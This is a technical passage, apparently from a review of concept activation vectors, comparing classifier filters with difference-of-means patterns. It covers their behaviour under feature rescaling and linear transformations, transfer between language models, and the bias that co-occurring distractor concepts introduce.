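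$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

which is the concept direction. The method works because the Fisher filter is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference of means, so multiplying by $\Sigma$ undoes the inverse.

For any linear classifier, $\Sigma w$ is the covariance of each feature with the classifier's score, $w \cdot a(x)$. The conversion is therefore the pattern formula with the score in place of the concept label. An analyst can score every example and compute the covariance of the scores with each feature without building the full covariance matrix. This makes the computation much easier in large layers, since the matrix for 131,072 features has about 17 billion entries. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations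 in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, calculates its patterns this way. The method also requires no concept labels, so an analyst can use it with somebody else's classifier and a set of unlabelled activations.

The drawback is that a score can differ from the label. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* makes this point about a model that predicts people's age from brain connections, where the conversion uses the predicted age and not the actual one. Splitting the overall covariance into its two parts shows when the difference matters:

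$$\Sigma w = p(1-p)(w \cdot \Delta)\,\Delta + \Sigma_W w .$$

The first term always points along the difference of means, $\Delta$. The second term describes how the features vary with the score among examples with the same label. For the Fisher filter, this second term also points along $\Delta$, but for other weights it generally does not. The worse the classifier separates the groups, the more the second term contributes, so a poorly fitted classifier can give a pattern that mostly describes distractors.

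Strong regularisation causes a similar error. With a penalty of $\lambda = 1$, the ridge filter in the 45-degree example was (1, −0.25), which is 14 degrees from the concept. The conversion turns it into (1.125, 0.25), which is 13 degrees from the concept on the other side. Schnoor and colleagues point out that a heavily penalised ridge regression is essentially a pattern-CAV already. Converting it moves it away from the concept direction, from (1, 0) to (1.25, 0.5), which is 22 degrees off.

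Overfitting is less of a problem than one might expect. With more features than examples, a regression with a negligible penalty usually reproduces every training label exactly. Its training scores then equal the labels, so the conversion returns exactly the training data's difference of means, even if the classifier is useless on new images.

Brain researchers treat converted weights with some caution. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the absolute size of its patterns, partly because regularisation can affect their signs. That would not work for a CAV, because its signs determine whether the concept appears to raise or lower the output. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* recommends converted models for interpretation but not for predicting new brain responses, because they are not guaranteed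 to be suitably regularised. An analyst who has the concept labels can avoid these problems by computing the difference of means directly.

### Both vectors in one family

Fel and colleagues connect the two vectors through continuum regression, a method that Stone and Brooks published in 1990. It rates a direction $v$ of length 1 by two quantities. The predictivity $R^2(v)$ is the squared correlation between the projection $v \cdot a(x)$ and the concept label. The variance $V(v) = v^\top \Sigma v$ measures how much activations vary along $v$ for any reason. For a chosen number $\gamma \ge 0$, the method finds the direction that maximises

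$$R^2(v)\,V(v)^\gamma .$$

At $\gamma = 0$, only predictivity counts, and the result is the filter. At $\gamma = 1$, the result is the difference of means. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, variance dominates and the result approaches the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, regardless of the labels.

The proof for $\gamma = 1$ is short. With equal groups and labels of +1 and −1, the projection has a covariance of $v \cdot \Delta / 2$ with the label, and the label has a variance of 1. It follows that $R^2(v) = (v \cdot \Delta)^2 / 4V(v)$, and therefore

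$$R^2(v)\,V(v) = \frac{(v \cdot \Delta)^2}{4} \ \le\ \frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2}{4} .$$

The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for a vector of length 1, and the two sides are equal exactly when $v$ is parallel to $\Delta$.

In the 45-degree example, the three directions compare as follows:

| Direction | Angle from the concept | Predictivity | Variance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
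| Filter, (1, −0.5) | −27° | 0.250 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 0° | 0.200 | 1.250 | 0.250 |
| Principal component, (1, 0.78) | +38° | 0.095 | 1.640 | 0.155 |

The concept's direction lies between the filter and the principal component. The filter tilts away from the distractor to reduce its variance, while the principal component tilts towards the distractor because it contributes so much variance.

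The proof shows that the difference of means maximises predictivity times variance, but it gives no separate reason to maximise that product. For a given set of labels, the product is proportional to the squared covariance between projection and label, and the regression formula already uses that covariance. The reason to choose $\gamma = 1$ is still that distractors independent of the label drop out at that value. Fel and colleagues also tested directions from across the family by training models not to rely on them, and the section on correcting a model gives the results.

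The principal component also explains the errors of the covariance conversion. Multiplying a vector by $\Sigma$ stretches it most along the directions with the most variance, generally turning it towards the principal component. One multiplication turns the Fisher filter into the difference of means. A second gives (1.25, 0.5), which is 22 degrees past the concept, and further multiplications approach the principal component at 38 degrees. A heavily penalised filter starts near the difference of means, so a single multiplication turns it past the concept.

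### Graded labels and sparse patterns

The regression formula also works for labels $t$ that are not yes-or-no, such as the amount by which an analyst has brightened each photograph. Although there are no longer two groups to compare, the covariance divided by the variance of $t$ gives the average change in each feature per unit of brightness. This assumes that the features change roughly linearly with brightness. If a feature rises and then falls, its slope can be zero even though the concept affects it. Pahde and colleagues leave labels of this kind to future research.

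An analyst who expects a concept to affect only a few features can add a penalty on the absolute values of $h$, as in lasso regression. Pahde and colleagues, following a suggestion by Haufe and colleagues, mention such constraints as an advantage of the regression form. Because each feature is fitted separately, the penalty moves every entry of the pattern towards zero by the same fixed amount and sets entries smaller than that amount to exactly zero. This removes many small sampling errors, but it can also remove the concept. In the example with the noisy distractor, where the difference of means was (1, 2), a penalty strong enough to delete the chance difference of 2 would also delete the concept's shift of 1. Comparing each entry with its own sampling error avoids this, because the concept's shift is five times its typical error of 0.2, while the distractor's difference is no larger than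 its typical error.

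## In what sense is the direction unaffected by feature scaling?

Rescaling a feature changes the direction of a pattern-CAV. If one feature's values become ten times as large, its entry in the vector does too. But the shift that the concept causes in the activations changes in the same way, so the vector still matches the concept. A classifier's weight on that feature instead becomes a tenth as large, which generally turns a filter-CAV away from the concept.

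The pattern-CAV is equivariant under feature scaling, meaning that it changes with the features according to a fixed rule. Pahde and colleagues call it invariant, which would mean that it stays the same, but their proof shows that it scales with the features. A table's length is equivariant under a change of units, since it is 2 in metres and 200 in centimetres, but the ratio of its length to its width is invariant. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that in an analysis of activations, the vector should be equivariant and the conclusion that an analyst draws from it should be invariant. With CAVs, that conclusion usually rests on concept sensitivity.

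### Rescaling one feature

The units of a feature are partly arbitrary. Cain (2026) points out in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by its inverse, leaves every output unchanged. For example, we can multiply a single feature by a number $c$ and divide the next layer's weights on it by $c$. Two networks can therefore compute the same function with features in different units, and an explanation of what they rely on should be the same for both.

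The pattern-CAV's entry for feature $k$ is $h_k = \mathrm{cov}(a_k, t)/\mathrm{var}(t)$. Multiplying the feature by $c$ multiplies the covariance by $c$ and doesn't change the label's variance, so the new entry is $c\,h_k$. The other entries stay the same because the regression treats each feature separately. The ground-truth concept direction is the difference between an input's activations with and without the concept, so its entry for feature $k$ is also multiplied by $c$.

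For the filter, Pahde and colleagues prove the opposite rule in the case of logistic regression without a penalty. Suppose that the weights $w$ and offset $b$ fit the original data best. Let $a^{(c)}$ be an activation after the rescaling, and let $w^{(c)}$ be the same as $w$ except that entry $k$ is $w_k/c$. Then

$$w^{(c)} \cdot a^{(c)} + b = w_1 a_1 + \dots + \frac{w_k}{c}\,(c\,a_k) + \dots + w_m a_m + b = w \cdot a + b .$$

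Every example keeps its score and therefore its predicted probability, so $w^{(c)}$ has the same likelihood on the rescaled data as $w$ had on the original data. Any other weights for the rescaled data correspond in the same way to weights for the original data, none of which has a higher likelihood than $w$, so $w^{(c)}$ is the best fit to the rescaled data. The same is true of least squares without a penalty and any other fit whose objective depends on the weights only through the scores.

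The filter's direction stays correct under rescaling only if it was correct before and lies either entirely along the rescaled feature or at right angles to it. Even when the ideal filter is aligned this way, a small error in the fitted filter can become a large one. In a two-feature demonstration, Pahde and colleagues let the concept shift only the first feature and multiplied that feature by 1,000. An ideal filter would point along (1, 0) both before and after the rescaling. But if sampling noise makes the fitted filter (1, 0.05), which is 3 degrees off, the rescaling changes it to (0.001, 0.05), which is 89 degrees off.

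The proof assumes that a best fit exists. When the training examples are perfectly separable, as they usually are in large layers, the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow and never reaches a maximum. The result is then determined by the program's stopping rule or a penalty, whose effect generally depends on the units in a more complicated way.

### The same network in three sets of units

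Suppose a concept raises each of two features by 1, and the noise in the features is uncorrelated, each with variance 1. The difference of means is (1, 1), and so is the filter, because the noise is isotropic. If the output is the first feature minus the second, its gradient is (1, −1). Adding the concept raises both features equally and leaves the output unchanged, so both vectors correctly give a sensitivity of 0.

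If we multiply the first feature by 10 and divide the head's weight on it by 10, the output for every input stays the same, but the gradient becomes (0.1, −1). The table also includes the case where the first feature is divided by 10.

| First feature multiplied by | Concept shift and pattern-CAV | Filter-CAV | Gradient | Sensitivity with the pattern | Sensitivity with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
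| 0.1 | (0.1, 1) | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 0 | 99 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | (10, 1) | (0.1, 1) | (0.1, −1) | 0 | −0.99 |

With the pattern-CAV, the contributions of the two features always cancel. In the last row, for example, they are 0.1 × 10 = 1 and −1 × 1 = −1. With the filter, the first feature contributes only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the analyst would conclude that the concept lowers the output. If the first feature had become ten times smaller instead, the analyst would have concluded that the concept raises the output. The gradient is the same for every example here, so the filter's TCAV score is 0 in one set of units and 1 in the other.

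In the last row, the first feature has 100 times the variance of the second, and the filter is 79 degrees from the concept's direction. This is the largest angle that the Kantorovich inequality allows for that variance ratio. The noise in the two features is uncorrelated, so the angle is due to their unequal scales and not to a distractor.

### Any linear change of the activations

Rescaling one feature is a special case of multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix $M$, which can also mix features together. If each activation $a$ becomes $a' = Ma + d$, where $d$ is a constant vector, the mean of any group of activations changes in the same way. Subtracting one mean from another cancels $d$, so the difference of means $\Delta$ becomes $M\Delta$. The concept's shift in each example is also multiplied by $M$.

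An unpenalised filter $w$ must still give every example the same score, apart from a constant that the offset can absorb. This requires $w' \cdot Ma = w \cdot a$ for every activation, so the filter changes by the transpose of the inverse matrix, written $M^{-\top}$. By the chain rule, so does the gradient $\nabla$ of the output:

$$\Delta' = M\Delta, \qquad w' = M^{-\top} w, \qquad \nabla' = M^{-\top}\nabla .$$

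The matrices cancel when a gradient meets a shift, but not when it meets a filter:

$$\nabla' \cdot \Delta' = \nabla^\top M^{-1} M \Delta = \nabla \cdot \Delta, \qquad \nabla' \cdot w' = \nabla^\top (M^\top M)^{-1} w .$$

A sensitivity computed from a filter is the dot product of the gradient and the filter, which both change by the inverse rule. After the transformation $M$, this product equals the original $\nabla \cdot w$ for every gradient and filter only if $M^\top M$ is the identity matrix, meaning that $M$ is a rotation or a reflection.

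Changing the features' units doesn't change the filter's scores, so how well it detects a concept, measured by its separability (AUC), stays the same too. In the example above, the filter has an AUC of 0.84 in all three sets of units. The pattern-CAV also has an AUC of 0.84 in the original units, but this drops to 0.76 when the first feature is made ten times larger, because its score then depends almost entirely on that feature.

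Yao and colleagues prove that, with two or more features, no fixed rule can turn a filter alone into a shift and remain correct under every invertible change of units. The rule needs further information. The covariance conversion of Haufe and colleagues gets this information from the data. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ becomes $M\Sigma M^\top$, so the converted filter becomes

$$\Sigma' w' = M\Sigma M^\top M^{-\top} w = M\Sigma w ,$$

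which is the rule for a shift. In the last row of the table, the within-class covariance matrix has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and turns the filter (0.1, 1) into (10, 1). The overall covariance matrix gives the same direction.

A suitable choice of $M$ can make the within-class covariance isotropic. Statisticians call this whitening, and Cain describes it as one choice of units among many. In whitened units, the Fisher filter and the difference of means are the same vector. They differ in the original units because shifts and weights convert by different rules. Converting the whitened vector back as a shift gives the difference of means, and converting it back as a set of weights gives the filter.

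The rules hold only locally for nonlinear changes, such as those from one layer of a network to the next. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) states them for shifts and gradients, replacing $M$ with the Jacobian, the matrix of the change's derivatives. The Jacobian varies between activations, so no single matrix converts a CAV from one layer into the CAV of the next. The same concept can therefore have different sensitivities at two layers even if the analyst makes no mistake.

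### Carrying vectors from one model to another

Researchers who transfer vectors between language models need both rules. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map (with an offset) from a small model's activations to a larger model's, and another map back, in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They used these maps to transfer sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that adds it to the reconstructed activation. To use the small model's autoencoder in the larger model, one can map the larger model's activation down, apply the autoencoder, and map the result back up. The downward map therefore converts the vectors that detect features, and the upward map converts the vectors that add them.

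In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker use the same two rules to move concept vectors between LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fit maps between each pair of models on 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels. The map $M_{A \to B}$ from model A to model B turns a steering vector $\delta$ into $M_{A \to B}\,\delta$. A probe $w$, a vector for detecting a concept, becomes $M_{B \to A}^\top w$ in model B. The two maps cannot be exact inverses because the models have different numbers of features. If they were, $M_{B \to A}^\top$ would be the inverse transpose of $M_{A \to B}$, as in the rules above.

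Sadeghi and Becker also tried each type of vector with the wrong rule, making twelve comparisons across two concepts and six ordered pairs of models. Under the correct rule, the transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probe. Under the rule for steering vectors, they kept 62 to 87 per cent in the eight comparisons where Gemma was not the target model, but at most 17 per cent in the four where it was. In one of those four, the transferred probe did worse than chance.

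The steering vectors, which were differences of means, also did better under their own rule than under the rule for probes in all twelve comparisons. Under their own rule, they had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the target model's own vector. Under the rule for probes, the vectors taken from Gemma had almost no effect or a slightly negative one.

As a further check, they fitted a map restricted to rotations and reflections, for which the two rules give the same vector. Probes transferred with this map worked about as well as under the correct rule in ten of the twelve comparisons. The comparisons share three models, and the maps fitted the concept texts much worse than neutral texts, so the percentages could be quite different for other models. But if probes and steering vectors changed in the same way, it would be hard to explain why each type of vector does better under its own rule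 every time.

### How a penalty changes the filter

The proof for logistic regression does not cover the penalised classifiers that analysts usually fit. If a feature's values are multiplied by ten, a weight one-tenth the size has the same effect on the score. The lasso penalty on that weight is one-tenth as large, and the ridge penalty, which uses squared weights, is one-hundredth as large. Penalised classifiers therefore favour features with large values. Yao and colleagues note that a penalty on squared weights leaves a filter equivariant only under changes that preserve distances, such as rotations.

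In the two-feature example, a ridge filter is (1, 1) in the original units whatever the penalty. After the first feature becomes ten times larger, the ridge formula from above, $(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta$, gives these vectors (with the second entry set to 1):

| Penalty λ | Ridge filter | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.1, 1) | −0.99 |
| 10 | (1, 1) | −0.90 |
| 100 | (5.05, 1) | −0.50 |
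| 1,000 | (9.1, 1) | −0.09 |
| no limit | (10, 1) | 0 |

As the penalty grows, the filter moves from the inverse rule towards the rule for shifts. At $\lambda = 10$, it happens to be the same vector as before the rescaling, so it is literally invariant. The sensitivity is still badly wrong, because the concept's shift has changed from (1, 1) to (10, 1).

The effect of a penalty $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the activations. According to Sadeghi and Becker, the average within-class variance per feature is about 0.01 in LLaMA and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. A penalty of 1 is therefore 100 times the average variance in LLaMA, which brings the filter close to the difference of means. In Gemma, the same penalty is less than a four-thousandth of the average variance and has little effect along directions of typical variance. Sadeghi and Becker therefore express $\lambda$ as a multiple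 of the average variance. This corrects for a scale factor that all features share, but not for differences in scale between features in the same layer.

A penalty also makes the pattern-CAV depend on the features' units. The sparse version described above moves every entry towards zero by the same fixed amount. If that amount is 0.5, an entry of 1 becomes 0.5. If the feature is multiplied by ten, the entry is 10 before the penalty and 9.5 after it, but an equivariant vector would have 5.

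### Standardising the features first

Many analysts standardise their features before fitting a classifier. They subtract each feature's average and divide by its standard deviation, $s_k$, so that all features have a variance of 1. The resulting vector is in standardised units, and the way back depends on what kind of vector it is:

- For a pattern-CAV, multiply each entry by $s_k$.
- For a filter, divide each entry by $s_k$.

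An analyst who prefers to stay in standardised units must convert the gradient instead, by multiplying its entries by $s_k$.

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) compared sentiment vectors computed by logistic regression and by differences of means in four language models. They split their texts into halves, computed a vector from each half, and measured the cosine similarity between the two. They had standardised the features only for logistic regression, so they applied the rule for filters and divided the regression weights by the standard deviations before comparing the methods. The differences of means agreed better between halves in all 23 combinations of model, language and way of reading the activations. This comparison somewhat favours the differences of means, because the researchers had chosen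 the layers where those vectors were most consistent. They also point out that converting the weights does not undo the effect that standardising has on the regression penalty.

Without a penalty, standardising makes no difference to a filter once the analyst has converted it back. In the last row of the table of units, the standard deviations have a ratio of 10 to 1. Standardising makes the filter proportional to (1, 1), which matches the concept's direction in those units, and the converted gradient is proportional to (1, −1), so the sensitivity is correctly 0. But if the analyst converts the filter back by dividing, it becomes (0.1, 1) again, and the error returns. To benefit from standardising, the analyst has to compute the sensitivity in standardised units or convert the vector as if it were a shift.

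With a penalty, standardising the features does change the result, usually for the better, because the penalty then applies equally to all of them. In this example, the ridge filter is (1, 1) in standardised units at every penalty strength. Pahde and colleagues found that rescaling also improves the alignment of filters in real networks.

Standardising cannot remove a distractor that affects several features, because it rescales each feature but leaves the correlations between them unchanged. In the 45-degree example from the section on distractors, both features already have a within-class variance of 1, and the filter is still 27 degrees from the concept. Standardising by the overall standard deviations, which also include the concept's effect, reduces the angle only to 24 degrees. Whitening removes the correlations, but it requires the whole covariance matrix, and the filter in whitened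 units is the difference of means.

### Cosines, lengths and top neurons

Cosine similarity depends on the units even when both vectors change by the same rule. Cain showed this with a small network trained on handwritten digits and a convolutional network trained on photographs. He multiplied the activations of each by an invertible matrix and adjusted the final classifier to compensate. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two activations changed by an average of 0.13 in the digit network and 0.05 in the photograph network. In both, about two of the ten nearest neighbours of a typical activation changed.

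Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found a similar problem in linear models whose predictions depend on products of learned vectors. In some of these models, cosine similarities can be arbitrary, because scaling a dimension up in one set of vectors and down by the same factor in the other changes the similarities but not the predictions. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from the training, not the measure, since training the model on vectors of length 1 prevents such rescaling. That doesn't help with ordinary image classifiers, because their training does not fix the lengths of a layer's activations.

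How arbitrary the units are also depends on the part of the network. In a transformer, each attention head takes dot products between vectors called queries and vectors called keys. Yao and colleagues point out that many changes to the queries can be offset by opposite changes to the keys, which leaves these products the same. The function that the model computes therefore does not determine the angles between queries. But these changes do not affect the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output, so they are not a reason to avoid measuring angles there.

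The alignment between a CAV and the ground-truth concept direction is a cosine similarity, so it depends on units too. Suppose the concept shifts only the first feature, by 1, and sampling error makes the difference of means (1, 1), which is 45 degrees off. If the first feature becomes ten times larger, the two vectors become (10, 0) and (10, 1), and the angle between them falls to about 6 degrees, but the error in the sensitivity stays the same. Comparing the alignment of two CAVs at the same layer is fair in this respect, because both are in the same units, but a higher alignment at another layer does not necessarily mean more accurate sensitivities.

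Dividing a CAV by its length makes the size of its sensitivities, but not their signs, depend on the features' units. Suppose one concept raises the first feature by 1, another raises the second by 1, and the gradient is (1, 1). Both sensitivities are 1. If we multiply the first feature by ten, the gradient becomes (0.1, 1) and the first concept's shift becomes (10, 0), so its sensitivity is still 1. But if we divide each vector by its length, the first concept's sensitivity falls to 0.1, and the second concept appears ten times as important. An analyst who wants to compare how much adding each concept to an input changes the output should therefore keep the differences of means at their full length. Units also affect methods that remove a concept by projecting it out of the activations (see the section on correcting a model).

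Analysts sometimes interpret a CAV from its "top neurons", the features with the largest absolute entries. Pahde and colleagues do this by showing the image regions most relevant to those neurons, along with each neuron's share of the vector's total absolute value. In the two-feature example, multiplying the first neuron's values by ten raises its share of the pattern-CAV from 50 to 91 per cent, while its share of the filter falls to 9 per cent. Dividing each entry of a pattern-CAV by the feature's standard deviation gives a ranking that does not depend on feature scale. This ranking measures how strongly the concept shifts each feature relative to its usual variation. Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of the gradient also removes the units, and ranks features by how much they contribute to the concept's effect on the output.

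## What happens when a distractor appears together with the concept?

If a distractor is more common among the examples with the concept than among those without it, part of its effect ends up in the pattern-CAV. Collecting more examples of the same kind does not remove it. Pahde and colleagues prove that independent noise averages out, and they count the signals of other concepts as noise. The proof therefore covers another concept only if that concept is equally common in both sets of examples. They leave the separation of correlated concepts to future research.

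### How much of the distractor gets in

Suppose that photographs of skin with a band-aid often show a ruler as well. Let $\mu_0$ be the average activation of photographs with neither, $s$ the shift that a band-aid causes and $d$ the shift that a ruler causes. If a fraction $q_+$ of the examples with a band-aid and a fraction $q_-$ of those without one contain a ruler, then

$$\Delta = (\mu_0 + s + q_+ d) - (\mu_0 + q_- d) = s + (q_+ - q_-)\,d .$$

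The pattern-CAV is the concept's shift plus the product of the ruler's shift and the difference in ruler frequency between the two sets. If there are several distractors, each adds its own term. For a graded distractor such as brightness, the shift is multiplied by the difference between its average levels in the two sets.

For example, suppose a band-aid shifts the activation by (1, 0) and a ruler shifts it by (0, 2), with rulers in 80 per cent of the positive examples and 30 per cent of the negative ones. The ruler then contributes 0.5 × (0, 2) = (0, 1), so the pattern-CAV is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the concept's direction. A stronger distractor causes the same error with a smaller imbalance, so if a ruler shifted the activation by (0, 20), a gap of five percentage points would be enough.

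### Why a classifier does better in this example

Suppose each feature also has independent noise with a variance of 0.1. Only some photographs in each group have a ruler, which adds a variance of $q(1-q) \times 2^2$ to the second feature. This is 0.64 for the positive examples and 0.84 for the negative ones, or 0.74 on average. With the noise included, the within-class variance is 0.1 for the first feature and 0.84 for the second. The Fisher filter divides each entry of (1, 1) by the matching variance, giving (10, 1.19), which is only 7 degrees from the concept.

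The filter does well because rulers are an unreliable sign of a band-aid. Many photographs have one without the other, so the second feature varies a lot within each group and gets little weight. This advantage shrinks as the two concepts become harder to tell apart:

| Rulers with / without a band-aid | Error of the pattern-CAV | Error of the Fisher filter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0° | 0° |
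| 60% / 50% | 11° | 1° |
| 80% / 30% | 45° | 7° |
| 90% / 10% | 58° | 19° |
| 99% / 1% | 63° | 55° |
| 100% / 0% | 63° | 63° |

In the last row, every photograph shows either both a band-aid and a ruler or neither, so no method could separate their effects from these examples alone.

The filter's success also depends on the two shifts being at right angles. For isotropic noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and with $v$ as the average of $q(1-q)$ over the two groups, the filter is proportional to

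$$s + \frac{\sigma^2 (q_+ - q_-) - v\,(s \cdot d)}{\sigma^2 + v \lVert d \rVert^2}\; d .$$

The first term in the numerator is the co-occurrence bias, which the denominator makes much smaller than in the pattern-CAV if the noise is weak. The second term is the weight that cancels the distractor, and it is zero only if the shifts are at right angles. If a ruler shifted the activation by (2, 2), at the same frequencies as before, the pattern-CAV would be (2, 1), which is 27 degrees from the concept, and the filter would be 34 degrees from it on the other side. Switching to a classifier therefore may not help an analyst who suspects co-occurrence, because which vector is closer to the concept depends on the angle between two shifts that the analyst doesn't know.

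### Entangled concepts

Nicolson and colleagues studied co-occurrence with Elements, a set of artificial images that each contain four objects with a colour, a shape and a texture. They trained a network on each of three versions of the dataset. In the first, all combinations were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also have other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and all red objects were triangles. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle", which came from linear classifiers, had no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

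This similarity could have come from the examples or from the network. The example images for "red" contained four red objects in shapes that occur in the dataset. In the second version, these would all have been triangles, whereas the random negative images included other shapes. The "red" vector would then partly encode "triangle", because triangles were more frequent in the "red" examples than in the negatives. But a network trained on such data may also learn overlapping directions for the two concepts, so that making an object red moves the activation partly towards "triangle". Better examples would remove the first effect but should not remove the second, which is part of what the concept does in that network.

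The overlap changed which concepts seemed to matter for the class "striped triangles". Only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores in the first version, but red did too in the second. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score for red misleading, since the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. But this accuracy doesn't rule out that the network used red. Every red object in this version was a triangle, so a network that took redness as extra evidence for a triangle would have made no mistakes either. Testing the network on images of red squares could show whether it did so.

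CAVs for different colours tended to point away from each other, so the CAV for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to how the network encodes mutually exclusive concepts, but comparing images of one colour with random images would produce it anyway. Suppose a network represents $k$ equally common colours by vectors of equal length at right angles. Subtracting the average representation of random images from that of red images then leaves a positive amount of red and a negative amount of every other colour. The cosine similarity between the differences for two colours is $-1/(k-1)$, which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues did find weaker negative similarities in the six-colour version of Elements than in the three-colour version.

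The same problem occurs in photographs, though it is less clear-cut. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the CAVs most similar to the one for "sidewalk" were those for bicycles, roads and hedges. Many of the example photographs of hedges also showed a path or road nearby. Random photographs show roads less often, so using them as negative examples builds this imbalance into the vector.

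### What the negative examples leave in

The melanoma study by Nicolson and colleagues shows how hard it can be to find better negative examples. They trained CAVs for clinical features of skin lesions, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, with 70 images per concept. The classifiers were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate when the negative examples were random images of lesions. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent when the negatives were images that experts had marked as lacking the feature altogether. But with these negatives, the CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a positive similarity (0.11) only to the CAV for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", and a zero or negative similarity to those for every other concept.

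The formula for the difference of means suggests why. All the positive examples for both concepts contain some kind of vascular structure, and none of the negative ones do, so both vectors contain the full shift for "has vascular structures". Comparing regular structures directly with irregular ones would cancel this shift.

Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative images made the vectors similar. Sampling error could also contribute, because two differences of means that subtract the same average share its error. With sets of equal size and many features, two "concepts" with no effect would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that they could not interpret the TCAV scores of the medical CAVs with either choice of negative images.

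### Better examples and a second label

Using pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept removes the bias caused by every distractor, including those the analyst has not thought of, because each distractor appears equally often with and without the concept. The method assumes that making the pair changes nothing else. If someone pastes band-aids into photographs and leaves sharp edges, the edges appear in all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, so the vector includes their full effect.

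Where pairs are impossible, an analyst can balance the sets so that the distractor is equally common in both. For example, if a ruler appears in 40 of 50 photographs with a band-aid and 15 of 50 without one, discarding photographs until half of each set has a ruler leaves 20 with a band-aid and 30 without. Another method wastes less data. The analyst computes the difference in means between photographs with and without a band-aid, once for those with a ruler and once for those without, and then averages the two differences. Both methods require the analyst to know about the distractor, label it correctly and have examples of all four combinations of concept and distractor.

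Balancing the distractor across both sets corrects the pattern-CAV but not necessarily the filter. In the example where a ruler shifts the activation by (2, 2), putting rulers in half of each set reduces the pattern-CAV's expected error from 27 degrees to zero. The filter's error grows from 34 to 42 degrees, because the rulers' co-occurrence with the concept had been offsetting part of the weight that cancels rulers.

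Another option is to regress the activations on both labels at once. If $c$ and $z$ are 1 or 0 depending on whether a photograph contains a band-aid and a ruler, the model is $a(x) \approx c\,h + z\,k + b$, and the least-squares solution for the band-aid's vector is

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,c)\,\mathrm{var}(z) - \mathrm{cov}(a,z)\,\mathrm{cov}(c,z)}{\mathrm{var}(c)\,\mathrm{var}(z) - \mathrm{cov}(c,z)^2} .$$

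In the original example with equal groups, the variances of the labels are 0.25 and 0.2475, and their covariance is 0.125. The second feature has a covariance of 0.25 with the band-aid label and 0.495 with the ruler label, so the numerator of its slope on the band-aid label is 0.25 × 0.2475 − 0.495 × 0.125 = 0. The first feature has a slope of 1 on that label, so the regression returns (1, 0) for the band-aid. It returns (0, 2) for the ruler.

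This regression assumes that the two shifts add up, and its estimates become imprecise when the labels are strongly correlated. If the labels have correlation $r$, the sampling variance of the band-aid's vector is $1/(1-r^2)$ times what it would be with uncorrelated labels. The variance is about a third higher at frequencies of 80 and 30 per cent, and 25 times as high at 99 and 1 per cent.

An analyst must also decide which of the features that appear with a concept are part of it. For example, neckties nearly always appear with collars. Controlling for collars gives a vector for a necktie without a collar, which may not be what the analyst wanted to test.

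### Training vectors not to overlap

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, compute many pattern-CAVs together and penalise any overlap between them. They worked mainly with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often appear together there because both are common in pictures of men, and the separately computed CAVs for such attributes come out similar. The new objective is

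$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert C C^\top - I \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}}$ is the error of the pattern regressions and $C$ has one CAV per row. With CAVs of length 1, $CC^\top$ lists their cosine similarities, so the penalty is zero only if all of them are at right angles. For two CAVs with a cosine similarity of 0.5, it is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the penalty counts, and the analyst can give chosen pairs a larger weight.

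Three hundred rounds of training, starting from ordinary pattern-CAVs, made the vectors nearly or completely orthogonal in two image classifiers. The same happened with computer-generated birds, 70 per cent of which had a particular tail for their type of beak. Average separability (AUC) mostly rose at first and then settled at a slightly lower level. AUC rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". In a separate test on CelebA with random starting vectors, values of $\alpha$ from 0.0001 to 1 gave orthogonal vectors and a higher AUC than no penalty, but much larger values reduced the AUC sharply.

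When Erogullari and colleagues used the ordinary "necktie" vector to edit faces in an image generator, the vector also added moustaches and glasses. In the examples they show, the orthogonal vector added the necktie without them.

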